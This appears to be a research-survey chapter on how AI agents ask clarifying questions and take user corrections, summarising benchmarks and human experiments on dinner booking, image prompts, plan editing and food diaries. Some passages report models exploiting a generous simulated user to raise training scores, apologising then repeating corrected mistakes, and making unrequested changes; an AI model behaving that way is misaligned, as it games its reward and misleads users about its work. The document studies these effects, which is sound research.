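More recent general-purpose models still ask many unhelpful questions. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different personas. Across all models and tasks, 53% of the 609 questions were about something the user had already stated, and 24% were about a requirement the user had left out. On information-finding tasks, only GPT-6 Astra (23%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (12%) asked questions in more than 5% of cases.

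### Requirements the client doesn't know

Asking can also fail because the client has no answer. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online shop whose payments keep timing out. The owner asks an agent to add a way to retry them, not realising that most of the timed-out payments went through and only the confirmation got lost. A simple retry would charge those customers twice. The agent could discover from the payment records that they had already paid.

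The researchers use the term outcome alignment for the ability to work out and meet requirements like this one. Their benchmark, TiGanEval, has 64 software and research tasks with five requirements each. The first request covers at most two of them. The simulated user doesn't know all the others, but an agent can work them out from the project. After a failed attempt, the user reports a consequence, such as a double charge, without knowing the cause.

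The eight strongest models completed 61% to 83% of tasks on the first attempt when they had all the requirements, but 3% to 28% with the partial request. Each model's completion rate fell by 53 to 67 percentage points. After four attempts with feedback, they completed 23% to 63%. Telling them to treat the request as evidence of what the user needs, instead of as a complete specification, helped all of them, but most of the gap remained.

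Having the agent write a plan before starting did not raise first-attempt success for any of the three models tested. The agents often stopped investigating too early and then carried out an incomplete plan. No user reviewed these plans, so the result doesn't show whether having users review them would help.

In a sample of 100 failed attempts, 72 involved mishandled evidence. Some agents never ran the test that would have revealed the problem, while others ran it and ignored the result. Better questions to the user would not have fixed these failures. In the payment example, however, the agent could read the records and then ask the owner whether to check for an earlier charge before retrying. The owner could answer that immediately, despite never having thought of it.

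Such gaps also seem common outside the benchmark. Liu and colleagues examined 100 real coding sessions and found that 56% of the opening requests left out something the project turned out to need. Of the useful requirements that users added later, 52% could have been inferred from the project.

### Whether simulated clients answer like people

Nearly all of these results depend on simulated clients, so Tang and colleagues compared theirs with people. Nineteen participants played the operator in 79 sessions covering 22 of the planning tasks. They weren't experts in routing or staffing, so they could see the hidden facts on screen and check there whether a plan would work. The agent they worked with, based on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, also did these tasks with an uncalibrated simulated user, a language model that had only the facts and the rules for answering.

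People wrote shorter replies than the simulated user, and the two differed most in how they reacted to a wrong plan. People rejected the plan or gave a hint without stating the fact that would correct it in 43% of those replies, while the simulated user left out the fact in 7%. For example, a person might type "no, that won't work", whereas the simulated user would usually add that vehicle 1 has to be back by 10:00.

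When a simulated user explains each mistake, an agent can more easily succeed without asking good questions, because it can submit a guess, learn the missing fact and fix its plan. Scores based only on the final result can therefore make agents look better at asking than they are. Even when the simulated user's replies revealed less, GLM-5.3 Flash cut its impossible plans from 98% to 58% despite asking almost nothing. Tang and colleagues recommend judging an agent's questions by its first plan, before it receives any feedback.

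The effect on scores was less dramatic than the difference in replies:

| | With people | With the uncalibrated simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| First plan impossible | 32.9% | 48.5% |
| Final plan impossible | 7.6% | 6.1% |

The agent made more bad first plans with the simulated user than with people, and slightly fewer bad final plans, though the difference in final plans could be chance. The difference in first plans can't come from reactions to wrong plans, since the operator had not yet seen one. People revealed slightly more facts per reply than the simulated user, which may have helped. The bias can go either way, so researchers can't correct a score from a simulated client by subtracting a fixed amount.

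Tang and colleagues then used the human sessions to build a more realistic simulated user, which left out the correcting fact 48% of the time, and used it to compare the four models. They also tested the DeepSeek agent with both simulated users on 24 tasks. Its first plan was impossible on 16 tasks with the realistic user and 14 with the original, but on only one or two when every fact was supplied at the start. Missing facts therefore led to many more impossible first plans with either simulated user. Only the DeepSeek agent was tested with both, so it is unknown whether the choice of simulated user would change how the models rank.

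Other simulated clients have different faults. In SWE-Clar, a second model checked each reply before the agent saw it and sent back 561 of 4,418 for revision. Revision corrected 46% of those, so the agents received more reliable answers than the simulated client would have given alone. In *PersonaCUABench*, 78% of the simulated user's answers added details not in the task, and 9% contradicted the task. An agent in such a test can ask a good question and do worse because of the answer.

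The human sessions were not entirely realistic either. The participants had no real deliveries at stake, and they had instructions to answer only questions about specific things, which may have made some of them less forthcoming. But they also had every relevant fact on the screen, whereas a real dispatcher has to remember that vehicle 1 is due back at 10:00 and realise that the agent lacks this information.

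## Experiments with people: what clarifying questions change

Simulated clients can show whether an agent asks clarifying questions, but not how those questions affect a person. People answer carelessly, get tired of questions, and may read a result differently because of the conversation that led to it. Of two experiments from late 2026, one tested whether better questions produce better results, and the other tested whether questions change how closely people check what they get.

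### Hiding details to train a questioner

Pranav M R and colleagues wanted a small model to ask the questions with the highest value of information. Nobody can list those questions in advance, so the researchers hid part of each complete description and rewarded the model for recovering that part.

They used long descriptions of photographs from an existing dataset. The training works like this:

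1. A language model splits a description into at least 20 separate details and writes a yes-or-no check for each, such as "Is the background a blue sky?"
2. The software hides between 1 and 15 details, favouring the important ones, and a model writes a short request that contains only the rest.
3. The assistant, a small model called Qwen3-8B, reads the request and questions a simulated user. The simulated user has the full description but also has instructions to answer only what the assistant asks.
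4. The assistant writes a complete description for an image generator.
5. A judge model applies the checks for the hidden details to that description. The share that pass is the reward.

In one test case, the request describes a yellow, diamond-shaped caution sign on a dark pole, with two birds on a light pole nearby. It leaves out eight details, including that the sign shows a horse and buggy, that the horse and buggy face right, and that the sky is blue. An assistant that recovers only these three scores 3/8, or 37.5%. Weighted by importance, its score would be about 43%, because the horse and buggy have the highest weight. The researchers used equal weights in training, and the assistants ranked in the same order under both kinds of score.

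The assistant has 32 conversations about each request, and the training compares each conversation's score with the average of the 32. If the average is 40% and one conversation recovers five of the eight details (62.5%), the assistant becomes more likely to ask that conversation's questions again. A detail that the assistant can easily guess, such as a blue sky in a daytime scene, tends to raise all 32 scores, so it does little to reinforce any particular question.

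On 78 new images, with one question allowed per hidden detail, the untrained assistant recovered 27.7% of the hidden details and the trained one recovered 78.2%. Without questions, the untrained assistant recovered 14.8% and the trained one 13.6%, so training hadn't improved its guessing, and nearly all of the improvement came from the conversation.

A model can also raise its score by exploiting quirks of the simulated user, so the researchers had a judge model examine 667 of the simulated user's answers to the trained assistant. The simulated user volunteered only 1% of the hidden details in those answers. But the assistant had asked for 81% of them just by topic, for example by asking about the background without mentioning its colour. In 31% of its answers, the simulated user revealed two or more hidden details, despite instructions to give one. So the assistant had partly learned to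 ask broad questions of a simulated user that answered them generously, which is a useful skill with people if they answer the same way.

It learned less about when to stop asking. Every training conversation had a set number of questions, and when the researchers let the trained assistants decide how many to ask, they asked too few and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less of the hidden details. Training with simulated users who could lose patience didn't help. With impatient users, the version trained this way recovered 65.9% of the hidden details, compared with 69.1% for the version trained with patient users.

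### Better questions, tested with people

The researchers then ran a preregistered experiment, meaning they had committed to a plan beforehand. They later loosened one rule for excluding participants, which affected three people. The final data came from 76 people and 456 rounds.

In each round, a participant saw a photograph and wrote a prompt to recreate it with an image generator. The assistant then asked up to 15 questions, one at a time, and the participant could stop at any time. The generator produced a single image at the end of the round. Everyone did three rounds with the untrained assistant and three with the trained one. Participants were promised a bonus for close matches.

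| Average per round | Untrained assistant | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in questions and answers | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in image similarity | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The last row shows how much closer the final image was to the target photograph than an image generated from the participant's first prompt. Similarity is measured on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The trained assistant produced nearly twice the gain while asking roughly two fewer questions.

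But both gains are tiny in absolute terms. Which assistant people used explained less than 1% of the variation in how much their images improved. The score also doesn't measure whether anyone would notice the difference, and the participants did not rate the images. The researchers also measured how well the text matched the photograph, and the assistant's final description was a slightly worse match than the participant's first prompt, whichever assistant they had used. They suspect that the length of the text affects this measure. The generated images did improve, which matters more to someone who wants a picture.

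The advantage seemed to come from the questions. It was clear on every similarity measure when people answered three to five questions, but not on any measure when they answered one or none.

The trained assistant saved time even though its questions were about 21 words longer on average and people's answers were about 17 words longer. Rounds with the same number of answers took about the same time with either assistant, and each extra answer added about 46 seconds, so the trained assistant saved time only because people stopped sooner. The researchers suggest that people stopped when they felt they had said enough. People may also have found the long questions tiring. The experiment did not measure mental effort, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

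Training also changed the wording of the questions. The untrained assistant asked questions like "What color are the lanterns?", while the trained one tended to ask broader ones like "What specific elements should be included in the scene composition". Broad questions work well for someone with the target photograph on the screen, who can look for whatever they left out. All the missing details are underexpressed, in Ram and colleagues' terms, because the photograph determines every answer. A host who hasn't chosen a cuisine might get little from "What should the dinner include?" The researchers acknowledge that they did not test changing preferences, or decisions that users would rather leave to the assistant.

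The comparison also covers only one small model, before and after training. A stronger model might already ask better questions than either version. The experiment does show that a skill learned entirely with a simulated user can carry over to people, although the effect on the result was far smaller than in simulation.

### Earlier training methods

In *STaR-GATE*, Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024) had a model question a simulated person with an invented life story. GPT-4, which could read the story, wrote an ideal reply to that person's request. Out of every ten conversations, the researchers kept the one that made the ideal reply most probable and trained the model on its questions. After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's replies to the original model's on 72% of tasks, but the researchers did not test the model with people. When they trained it on questions alone,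 it lost the ability to answer, so they also trained it on some of its own replies.

In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) instead judged each reply by simulating the next few turns of the conversation. They rewarded success at the task, short conversations and high ratings from a judge model for how engaging the assistant was. This method can also reward replies other than questions, such as a suggestion or a partial draft.

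In an experiment, 201 people each wrote a document with one of three assistants: the untrained model, the same model instructed to ask questions, or the trained model. Compared with the untrained model, the trained one raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time by 10.4%. Instructing the untrained model to ask questions worked less well. People took longer with it than with either of the others, and one participant complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over." Another participant had to repeat information to the trained model. In a separate test, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training, but also on 28% of clear ones, up from 10%.

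Pranav M R and colleagues' method measures the effect of the questions more directly, because the researchers know exactly which details are missing. But it needs a complete description to start from, and few real tasks have one.

### People like being asked

The satisfaction scores in such studies are hard to interpret, because people may enjoy being asked questions even when the result doesn't improve. Tix and Binsted found signs of this in *Better Results Through Ambiguity Resolution*, a pilot in which eight people requested 14 short documents, such as letters and emails. An AI model wrote one version of each from the request alone and another after asking three questions. The participants gave both versions the same average score for quality, yet they felt positive about answering the questions. Eight people are too few to be conclusive, but *Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval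 Systems* (2024), a survey of research on AI search, cites a similar result for voice search, where clarification improved people's experience even when the system performed no better.

A larger study did find better documents. Tix (2024), in *Follow-Up Questions Improve Documents Generated by Large Language Models*, improved the questions and collected 71 documents from 65 people. Participants preferred the version written after questions in 41 cases and the other version in 25, with no preference in five. They could then ask for changes to either version. In the 36 cases where they did, they preferred the version with questions in 18 and the other in 13, a difference that could be due to chance. Several participants said the two versions had become more alike. This suggests that corrections can partly make up for questions the assistant didn't ask, at least for a one-page document.

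The preference may not have come entirely from the answers, because the model was also instructed to add "creative original insights" to the version with questions but not to the other. In the exit survey, 64% of participants agreed that the AI seemed more engaged because it asked questions, and 74% agreed that answering made them think about their request in new ways.

Both reactions are pleasant, but they could have opposite effects on how people read the result. People who have thought harder about a request may be better at finding a mistake in the answer, but those who feel that the assistant paid attention may not look for one.

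### Planting faults in the answer

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of clarifying questions with 180 people. Each participant worked through three of six everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment, buying a car or booking a Friday dinner for six in Chicago. The assistant asked half of the participants two questions before it answered, and answered the others straight away.

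Every decision had three parts, and every part combined a firm requirement with an open preference. The dinner worked like this:

| Part | Requirement | Question about preference | Fault in a faulty answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant | At most $45 each, including booking fees | Somewhere special but far, or ordinary but close? | Food costs $41, plus a $7 fee |
| Seating | All six at one table | Earlier or later? | One table for four and another for two |
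| Bill | Split six ways | Pay when booking, or at the restaurant? | The whole charge goes on the booker's card |

The researchers had prepared all the answers in advance, with one paragraph for each part. Everyone received one correct answer and two that each broke one requirement. In the group that was asked questions, one faulty answer broke a requirement in a part the assistant had asked about, and the other broke one in the part it hadn't asked about.

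Even the faulty paragraphs followed the preferences people had stated. Someone who wanted to eat early got an early booking, but at two tables. Participants who checked only their own preference would find nothing wrong. The requirements stayed on the screen beside the answer, so participants could find every fault by comparing the answer with them.

The researchers chose broken requirements over factual errors after a pilot in which six of the 21 participants found the broken requirement and only one found the factual error. The results may therefore not apply to mistakes that are harder to notice.

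The researchers timed how long people read each answer, then asked them whether they would use it unchanged. People who said no had to select the paragraphs they wanted changed and write a request to the assistant. A fault counted as reported only if this request described it.

| | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time reading the answer | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Time deciding what to do with it | 81.0 seconds | 60.4 seconds |
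| All answers accepted unchanged | 46% | 60% |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faults reported | 38% | 30% |
| Faults noticed, as recalled afterwards | 50% | 40% |
| Answers whose sources people opened | 46% | 37% |

The differences in time and acceptance are statistically significant, but those in the last three rows are not. This experiment therefore doesn't establish whether people who answered questions found fewer faults overall or just as many. By a standard calculation, reliably detecting a fall from 38% to 30% would take about 550 faulty answers in each group, and this experiment had 180.

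Satisfaction rose from 4.9 to 5.3 on a seven-point scale, and people's sense that the assistant understood what mattered to them rose from 4.9 to 5.4. They also felt less need to double-check its answers. Their general trust in the assistant did not differ significantly between the groups, so measuring only trust would have missed the change in behaviour. Their ratings of how useful the answers were did not differ significantly either.

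The reading times leave out the time people spent answering the questions, so they don't show that the whole exchange was quicker.

### Faults in what the assistant had asked about

People in the group that answered questions accepted 60% of faulty answers when the assistant had asked about the faulty part and 43% when it hadn't. Each of the 18 planted faults appeared equally often in both cases, so differences in how easy the faults were to spot don't explain the gap.

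Setting these figures beside those from the other group helps to locate the effect:

| Faulty answers | Asked about the faulty part | Asked only about the other parts | Asked nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer accepted unchanged | 60% | 43% | 39% |
| Faulty paragraph left as it was | 72% | 59% | 57% |
| Fault reported | 23% | 37% | 38% |

Most of the drop in reported faults came from the parts the assistant had asked about. When it had asked only about other parts, people caught the fault about as often as people who were asked nothing. Asking whether to eat early or late, for example, seems to have made people less likely to object to two tables, but to have had little effect on whether they objected to a single charge on one card.

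People read for about the same time wherever the fault was, so the questions may have changed what they looked for as well as how long they looked. Even when participants later said they had noticed the fault, they left the faulty paragraph unchanged in 24% of cases. When they said they had only suspected a fault, they left it unchanged in 90% of cases. These reports are weak evidence because participants gave them after the researchers had explained each fault.

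### Less scrutiny or a better fit

Zheng and colleagues consider two main explanations and acknowledge that their data cannot distinguish between them. One, from the theory of grounding, is that when an assistant asks about the seating and then follows the reply, people have evidence that it understood them and may treat the seating as settled. But they have only established that the assistant knows they want to eat early, not that it has checked the table.

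The other explanation is that the answers suited people better. The paragraphs followed people's stated preferences where the assistant had asked about them, and a randomly chosen option everywhere else. Someone who hadn't been asked might get a restaurant across town when they wanted one nearby, so they would have a good reason to request a change.

A better fit clearly explains some of the results. With clarifying questions, acceptance of correct answers rose from 61% to 76%, and requests for changes based on personal preference fell from 19% of answers to 11%. People still accepted correct answers more often than faulty ones, by 22 percentage points without questions and 24 with them.

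Part of the rise in accepted faulty answers, from 39% to 52%, also reflects better fit rather than more missed faults. Each faulty answer had two sound paragraphs, so a person without clarifying questions could reject it because they disliked the restaurant, without noticing the problem with the tables. People left the faulty paragraph itself unchanged in 57% of cases without questions and 66% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

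Shorter reading times are also ambiguous, because people may read faster without taking less care. If the assistant has already asked about their preferences, they have less to weigh up when the answer arrives. They have also just thought about the options, so the text may be easier to read.

Reported faults fell from 37% to 23% when the assistant had asked about the faulty part, and this fall is harder to explain away. An early booking may suit someone perfectly but still break the requirement for a single table, and participants had been told to check the requirements. Fit could still be the cause if people skim a paragraph that gives them what they asked for, or decide that eating early matters more than sitting together. Either way, they don't report a fault they might otherwise have reported. The experiment gives good reason to think that questions can reduce scrutiny of the matters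 they cover, but it doesn't show why.

### How to separate the explanations

An experiment could separate the explanations by giving people answers that fit their preferences without having the assistant ask. Researchers could collect everyone's preferences a week earlier, in a survey that covers many other things and has no apparent connection with the assistant. They would then assign people at random to four groups:

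| Group | What happens before the answer | Answer follows the person's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| A | The assistant asks two questions | Yes |
| B | Nothing | Yes |
| C | Nothing | Only by chance |
| D | The person reads about the same options, but the assistant doesn't ask | Yes |

Groups A and B would read the same kind of answer, with the same faults. If A reported fewer faults than B, something about the exchange would have to be the cause. If A and B reported equally few faults, and fewer than C, the better fit would explain the difference. Group D tests whether thinking about the options in advance is enough. If D reported as few faults as A, familiarity would explain the effect without any feeling of being understood.

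The main measure should be whether people report the planted fault, because acceptance also depends on taste. The week-old preferences would sometimes be out of date, so the researchers should repeat the survey after the task and check whether the results hold for people whose preferences stayed the same. The researchers would also need many more than 180 participants.

### Whether the questions are worth it

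Whatever the cause of the change in acceptance, its effect depends on how often an assistant's answers are faulty. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, two-thirds were. At the rates they found, asking clarifying questions before 300 such answers would lead people to accept roughly 15 more correct answers and 26 more faulty ones. If the same rates held but only 5% of answers were faulty, asking before 1,000 answers would lead people to accept about 142 more correct answers and six or seven more faulty ones.

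That seems worthwhile if the worst outcome is an unsuitable pair of earbuds, but perhaps not if one of the seven is a dinner that makes a guest with coeliac disease ill. The calculation also assumes that people would accept the same share of faulty answers when faults are rare. They might well accept a larger share, because an assistant that is nearly always right gives them little reason to check.

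Real stakes could have the opposite effect. The participants weren't going to eat or pay for this dinner, and they were checking someone else's requirements. A host with a coeliac guest may be far more alert to a missing mention of gluten. But participants also had the full list of requirements beside the answer, whereas most people have to remember their own. The questions were also better than average, because two researchers had picked the best of three candidates for each, and participants rated their usefulness at nearly 8 out of 10.

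Neither experiment measures the whole effect of asking. Pranav M R and colleagues measured whether questions improved the image, but participants could not reject or correct it. Zheng and colleagues measured how people judged the answers, but fixed the number of faults in advance, so better questions could not have reduced it. A fuller test would let the assistant write its own answers and let people correct them, then count the remaining faults.

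Zheng and colleagues suggest some remedies but tested none of them. The assistant could show which requirements it has checked and which parts of its answer rest on assumptions, instead of marking a whole topic as covered. It could also ask people to compare the answer with a particular requirement, though this takes effort and would soon become tiresome if done every time.

Their most practical suggestion is to have the assistant do the extra checking. It could recheck the parts it has asked about, where people seem most likely to miss a fault. For example, after asking whether the group wants to eat early or late, it could check the table again before showing the booking.

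## Experiments with people: editing outputs and revising plans

When a model's output in a chat isn't quite what people want, they have to type another message to get it changed. Some interfaces also let them edit the faulty part directly, or the plan behind it.

### One correction made three ways

Suppose the dinner assistant has reserved a table for half past seven and drafted an invitation to the other five guests. The invitation gives the time, opens with a joke the host likes, and promises a taxi home at half past ten. The host would now rather eat at eight.

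The host could ask the model to "make it eight o'clock". The model then writes a new invitation, and a good rewrite would also change the taxi time. But the model might also drop the joke, and the host has to reread the whole invitation to find out.

The host could instead select "half past seven" in the draft and replace it. This leaves the joke unchanged, but the taxi still comes at half past ten, and the restaurant still expects six people at half past seven.

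The host could instead open the assistant's plan and change the step that reserves the table. The booking, the invitation and the taxi will then agree if the assistant redoes everything that depends on that step. But the host has to find the right step, and the assistant has to carry out the new plan correctly.

The best method therefore depends on how much else in the draft should change. Selecting a phrase keeps the rest unchanged, which helps with the joke but not with the taxi.

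### Changing one part and keeping the rest

*DirectGPT* (Masson, Malacria and colleagues, 2023) applied the older idea of direct manipulation to a language model. The software keeps the current text, code or drawing in a fixed place on the screen and turns the user's actions into instructions.

When the user selects a phrase and types "synonym", the software sends the model the whole text with a blank where the phrase was, and asks it to rewrite only the phrase. The software then puts the reply into the blank, so the model can't alter the surrounding text.

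With dragging, a user editing a drawing of a flower can type "draw a black line from here to there", then drop a petal onto "here" and a point on the canvas onto "there". The software gives every shape an identifier and puts the petal's identifier and the point's coordinates into the instruction. In a text, it puts numbered markers around the chosen words, so the model can tell which of two identical words the user means. Dragging makes the reference exact, but the model may still change other things.

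Each finished command also becomes a button. Someone who has asked for one synonym can click "synonym" and then any other word. An undo button takes back one action at a time.

Twelve people tried DirectGPT and a copy of ChatGPT, both running GPT-3.5. All of them could program and had used ChatGPT before. They edited stories, code and simple drawings, with up to three minutes per task.

| Average per task | Copy of ChatGPT | DirectGPT |
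|---|---|---|
| Time | 117 seconds | 56 seconds |
| Prompts | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Words per prompt | 20.0 | 5.8 |
| Tasks that ran out of time | 35% | 8% |
| Own rating of closeness to the target, out of 5 | 3.9 | 4.8 |

The time limit cut off far more of the chat tasks, so the true difference in time is probably larger than the measured one. For code, the ratings of closeness hardly differed. Participants could write "the first inner for loop" and be understood, whereas they had fewer such names for the parts of stories and drawings.

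The chat version also made unwanted changes. When participants asked it to remove the nose from a smiley face, it often removed the eyes as well. With long texts, they struggled to check that everything else had stayed the same, and one participant called this "basically impossible".

The tasks suited DirectGPT because everyone had a fixed target to match and three of the four tasks in each set needed only local changes. Its designers also ran the test themselves, on a model that is now very old. Today's models probably leave more of a text unchanged, but a user who receives a whole new version still has to check what changed.

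A more recent system suggests that even a much stronger model can misread what people point to. *Inkitiate* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives people a canvas on which they write and draw requests to an agent that runs on GPT-5.6 Sol. A user might circle one day of an itinerary and write beside it what should change. While the agent works, a card shows how it has interpreted the request, and the user can stop the agent. If the request is unclear, the agent offers several interpretations, and the user picks one or writes another.

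Users can select whole objects, such as a picture or a page, and the software treats the selection as a boundary. A circle drawn inside an object is only a hint that the model has to interpret. One participant asked about the song "Sugar" in a list and got an answer about all eight songs. Another had to revise small changes to a map several times. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the agent had misread the marks or had read them correctly but made the wrong change.

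Eighteen people, nearly all graduate students, took part. All made requests and brought material onto the canvas, and 16 got the agent to explain, compare or revise it. Only seven completed a bonus task of arranging papers into a visual structure, partly because others ran short of time. While working on projects of their own choice, the participants made 181 requests, including 14 replies to the agent's questions. Nearly all of these requests contained handwritten words, and 39% used a mark to point at something.

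Participants rated the system's usability at 5.9 out of 7 and the effort it took at 2.8 out of 7. But nobody did the same tasks with a keyboard and mouse, so these ratings don't show that ink makes corrections faster or more accurate.

### Letting one change carry through

Protecting everything outside a selection is a mistake when other parts depend on the selected part, as they usually do in a food diary. If an AI model has recorded whole milk from a photograph of a meal, changing the entry to almond milk should also change the calories, fat and protein.

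Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Low-Burden Image-Based Dietary Assessment Through Human-AI Collaborative Correction*, built an app in which people point out what is wrong in a dietary record and the AI works out what else needs to change. People can type or speak a correction, choose one the AI suggests, or pick a picture of the right portion size. The AI then regenerates the record, and the user checks it before accepting it.

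Thirty people corrected five records this way and five in MyFitnessPal, a commercial food diary, where they had to search a database for the right foods and edit the amounts by hand.

| | Editing by hand | Describing the change |
|---|---|---|
| Workload, out of 100 (median) | 55.0 | 35.8 |
| Total time (mean) | 318 seconds | 251 seconds |
| Clicks (mean) | 43.7 | 21.4 |
| Average error in energy | 103 kcal | 72 kcal |
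| Average error in protein | 6.3 g | 6.8 g |
| Average error in carbohydrate | 11.9 g | 11.7 g |
| Average error in fat | 7.0 g | 5.7 g |

The differences in workload, time, clicks and energy are statistically significant, but those in protein, carbohydrate and fat are not. Twenty-seven of the 30 participants preferred describing the change. Clicks fell by half but time by only a fifth, presumably because people still had to describe the correction, wait for the new record and read it.

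Some of the advantage may come from practice, because everyone edited by hand first. The energy figures are harder still to interpret because the two apps used different databases and different ways of estimating nutrients, so the smaller error may have little to do with how people made corrections. The researchers had also developed one of the apps.

Participants also didn't have to find the mistakes, because a card told them what was in each meal and how the cook had prepared it. They only had to judge the portion. At home, someone would first have to notice that the record listed the wrong milk, as well as anything the AI changed without being asked. The study did not count such new errors. Participants felt more confident in the regenerated records (4 out of 5, compared with 3), but that is not very reassuring if they looked at them less closely.

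This result is compatible with the DirectGPT experiment, where typing was the slow method, because the two interfaces saved different kinds of effort. DirectGPT users typed less because they no longer had to explain where a change belonged. In the food diary, users didn't have to make every linked change themselves, so they clicked less. An interface could save both kinds of effort by letting people point at the milk, say what it should be, and see a list of everything that changed as a result. Liu and colleagues suggest highlighting such changes and letting users accept them one by one.

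### Corrections that don't take

A model may also fail to make the change the user asked for. When a user points out a wrong step in its reasoning, it may agree and apologise, then repeat the mistake. In *Deep Interaction*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by letting users edit the model's written reasoning.

Take the problem about Jay's snowballs, and suppose the model has written that 2 melt every hour instead of every 15 minutes. The user corrects that line. The software compares the old and new versions, and then:

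1. It shortens the steps before the edit and hides their numbers, so that the model is less likely to repeat its old answer from memory.
2. It puts the edited step in bold.
3. It deletes most of what followed, since those steps relied on the mistake.
4. A second model condenses what remains into a short hint, which the software sends along with the original question.

The researchers measured how often a model followed a correction and got the step in question right:

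| Model | Correction in a follow-up message | Edited reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67% | 79% |
| Claude 3.7 | 71% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 79% | 90% |

So between a fifth and a third of corrections sent as follow-up messages failed. More failed on the researchers' own collection of difficult science and maths problems, where follow-up messages fixed only 45% to 55% of the steps, depending on the subject, while edits fixed 63% to 72%. All three models in the table are much weaker than those of late 2026, which may respond better to follow-up messages.

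Editing may not explain all of the improvement, because the edited reasoning also replaces the failed conversation, and Laban and colleagues had already found that GPT-4o does much better when it gets the same information in a new conversation. The clean-up also has a large effect. Skipping it cut the correction rate by 23%, compared with 11% for replacing the edits with three rounds of conversation history.

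Most of this experiment also used a simulated user, played by a language model that had the correct solution and so always knew where the mistake was. As a check, students took over the user's role on 200 hard problems that the model being corrected had failed at first. They got it to the right answer on 172 within four rounds, compared with 150 for the simulated user. That comparison supports the simulation, at least for people who know the subject well. It doesn't show whether the students found editing quicker or easier than sending a message. The saving of about 40% that Zhou and colleagues report is in the amount of text the model processes.

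A model that follows edits more closely will also follow wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues warn that it may accept a user's mistake and then argue for it, though they don't measure how often this happens. If the host changes the dinner's date from Friday the 11th to Friday the 12th, an obedient assistant might move the booking and write to five guests. It would do better to point out that the 12th is a Saturday.

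### When people edit a plan

The largest of these experiments shows how often people's corrections do harm. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency and booking flights. The agent ran on GPT-3.5 and acted only in a simulation. It wrote a plan for each task and then turned each main step into one action.

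The researchers assigned people at random to four groups. One group had no control over the agent. Another could approve or change each action as the agent worked. A third could add, delete, rewrite or split steps of the plan before work began, and the last could do both. Three of the plans were sound and three had faults. The figures show how often the task came out right:

| Task | No control | Controls actions | Edits plan | Both |
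|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange (faulty plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit card payment (faulty plan) | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| TV repair booking (faulty plan) | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarms (sound plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Flights (sound plan) | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan (sound plan) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

On average, neither kind of control made a significant difference. Editing helped with the currency exchange, where the plan had put two transactions into one step, so the agent would carry out only one of them. People had to split the step to fix this, but few did, even though the instructions had explained the rule.

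Editing did significant harm in the alarm task, where the original plan needed no changes. Experts rated each plan's quality from 1 to 5. All three sound plans started at 5 and averaged between 4.3 and 4.8 after people edited them. People deleted steps more than twice as often as they added them, so some probably removed details the agent needed. The true harm may be slightly greater, because He and colleagues excluded four participants who produced several poor plans.

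Letting people control the agent's actions helped most with the trip to Japan. The plan was sound, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who saw that choice could correct it, but more than three-quarters of these trips were still wrong.

People who edited plans reported more mental strain, time pressure and frustration than people who only received them, and they were less confident in the plans. The group that did both took longer, and the researchers paid them for ten extra minutes.

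### Telling a sound plan from a plausible one

He and colleagues also asked everyone whether they trusted each plan to produce the right result. Averaged over the tasks, the people who couldn't edit the plans trusted sound and faulty ones at the same rate, 87%.

That comparison is a little unfair to them, because a flawed plan can still work. The experts marked down the credit card plan, but the agent made the payment correctly in 78% of the runs without any help, so most people were right to trust it. The currency plan is a better test, since it never worked unless somebody edited it. Between 80% and 89% of the people who couldn't edit it trusted it anyway.

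The plans looked competent because they had numbered steps and covered most of what the task required. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". The fault in the currency plan, a step that contained two transactions, was also specific to this software. Such a step isn't wrong in ordinary language, and many agents would carry out both transactions. People may be better at noticing a plan that books the wrong city.

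Even a careful reader can't foresee every failure from a plan. Of the 717 tasks that began with a plan of the highest quality, 235 still ended in the wrong result. In nearly half of those, the agent took the right kind of action but got a detail wrong, such as an amount or a date. In most of the others, the agent couldn't produce a valid action. Agents have become much more reliable since GPT-3.5, so fewer sound plans should now fail in these ways. But better models may also make faulty plans more convincing, and the experiment can't show whether people would catch them.

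### Help from someone who knows the answer

Results look much better when the person reviewing the plan knows how to do the task. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype from Microsoft that browses the web, runs code and works with files. The agent first writes a plan as a list of plain sentences. The user can edit the list or comment on it, and must accept it before work starts. Later, the user can pause the agent or take over its browser, and the agent can ask for help when it gets stuck.

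In an example from Mozannar and colleagues, an agent asked to buy a charger for a Surface laptop might plan to look on Amazon. The request is clear enough, but a user who knows that only Microsoft's own site sells the official charger can correct the plan before the agent wastes time.

A language model played the user in a test of the agent on 162 research questions. The agent alone answered 30.3% correctly. It answered 51.9% correctly with a simulated user that had a human-written plan for each question, and 42.6% with one that had no such plan but ran on a more capable model.

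Only part of these gains comes from plan review. The simulated users also helped when the agent got stuck, and they answered the question themselves when the agent had no final answer. The user with the human-written plans did this on 18% of the questions. That user also started with a good plan, unlike the people who approved the currency exchange because it looked fine.

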